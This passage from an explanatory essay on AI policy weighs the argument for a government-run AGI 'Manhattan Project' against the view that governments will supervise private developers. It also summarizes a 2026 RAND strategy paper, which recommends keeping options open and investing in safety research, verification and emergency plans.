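Aschenbrenner's case for a project is that no government will let a start-up control a weapon more powerful than its own army, that private companies can't protect such a system from foreign spies, and that someone has to be able to slow the race for safety's sake. He expects officials to act late and then suddenly, as in March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project also started slowly, with only $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's early research. The lack of a project in December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that there won't be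 one in 2028.

The pandemic response is a better guide to how quickly a government could fund an AGI project than to how quickly it could build the hardware. Congress can approve a trillion dollars in a week, but a large data center takes about two years to build. If officials wait until AGI is obviously close, they may only have time to take over what companies have already built.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises plausible, including that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that they lead to a government takeover. Governments have often bought militarily important technology from private firms without running the firms. The Cairo Review adds that a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and antitrust law. The state could get much of what it wants from private companies that hold security clearances,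 report to officials and serve the government first in a crisis. The Cairo Review also expects China to avoid a takeover, because a nationalized developer might lose its best researchers.

The events of 2026 support this second view. Each time officials wanted more from developers, they used contracts, threats, restrictions or voluntary agreements, and left the companies in private hands. A sudden shock could still change that. For the next few years, closer supervision of private developers seems considerably more likely than one pooled project, though some people will call either one a Manhattan Project.

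### Keeping options open

RAND's 2026 strategy paper advises the United States not to commit to one course yet. Clark (2026) summarizes its "Freedom of Action" strategy in *Import AI 473*. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which any such strategy would affect.) RAND describes seven possible strategies, ranging from American dominance, which is closest to a Manhattan Project, through joint development with China, to a worldwide moratorium. The best choice depends on facts nobody yet knows, such as how close the danger is, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether one country can gain a decisive lead.

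A national race looks more sensible if danger is far off and a decisive lead is possible, but it could be disastrous if danger is close, in which case RAND favors buying time and building defenses. RAND therefore recommends spending now on measures that would help in many scenarios, including AI safety research, better knowledge of what developers are building, ways to verify international agreements, and emergency plans.

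Clark thinks current American policy looks more like RAND's "acceleration" strategy, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. RAND's preparations would do little by themselves to speed up AGI, but a government that already knew where the chips were, which models were dangerous and how to secure them could stop a crash program or start one sooner.
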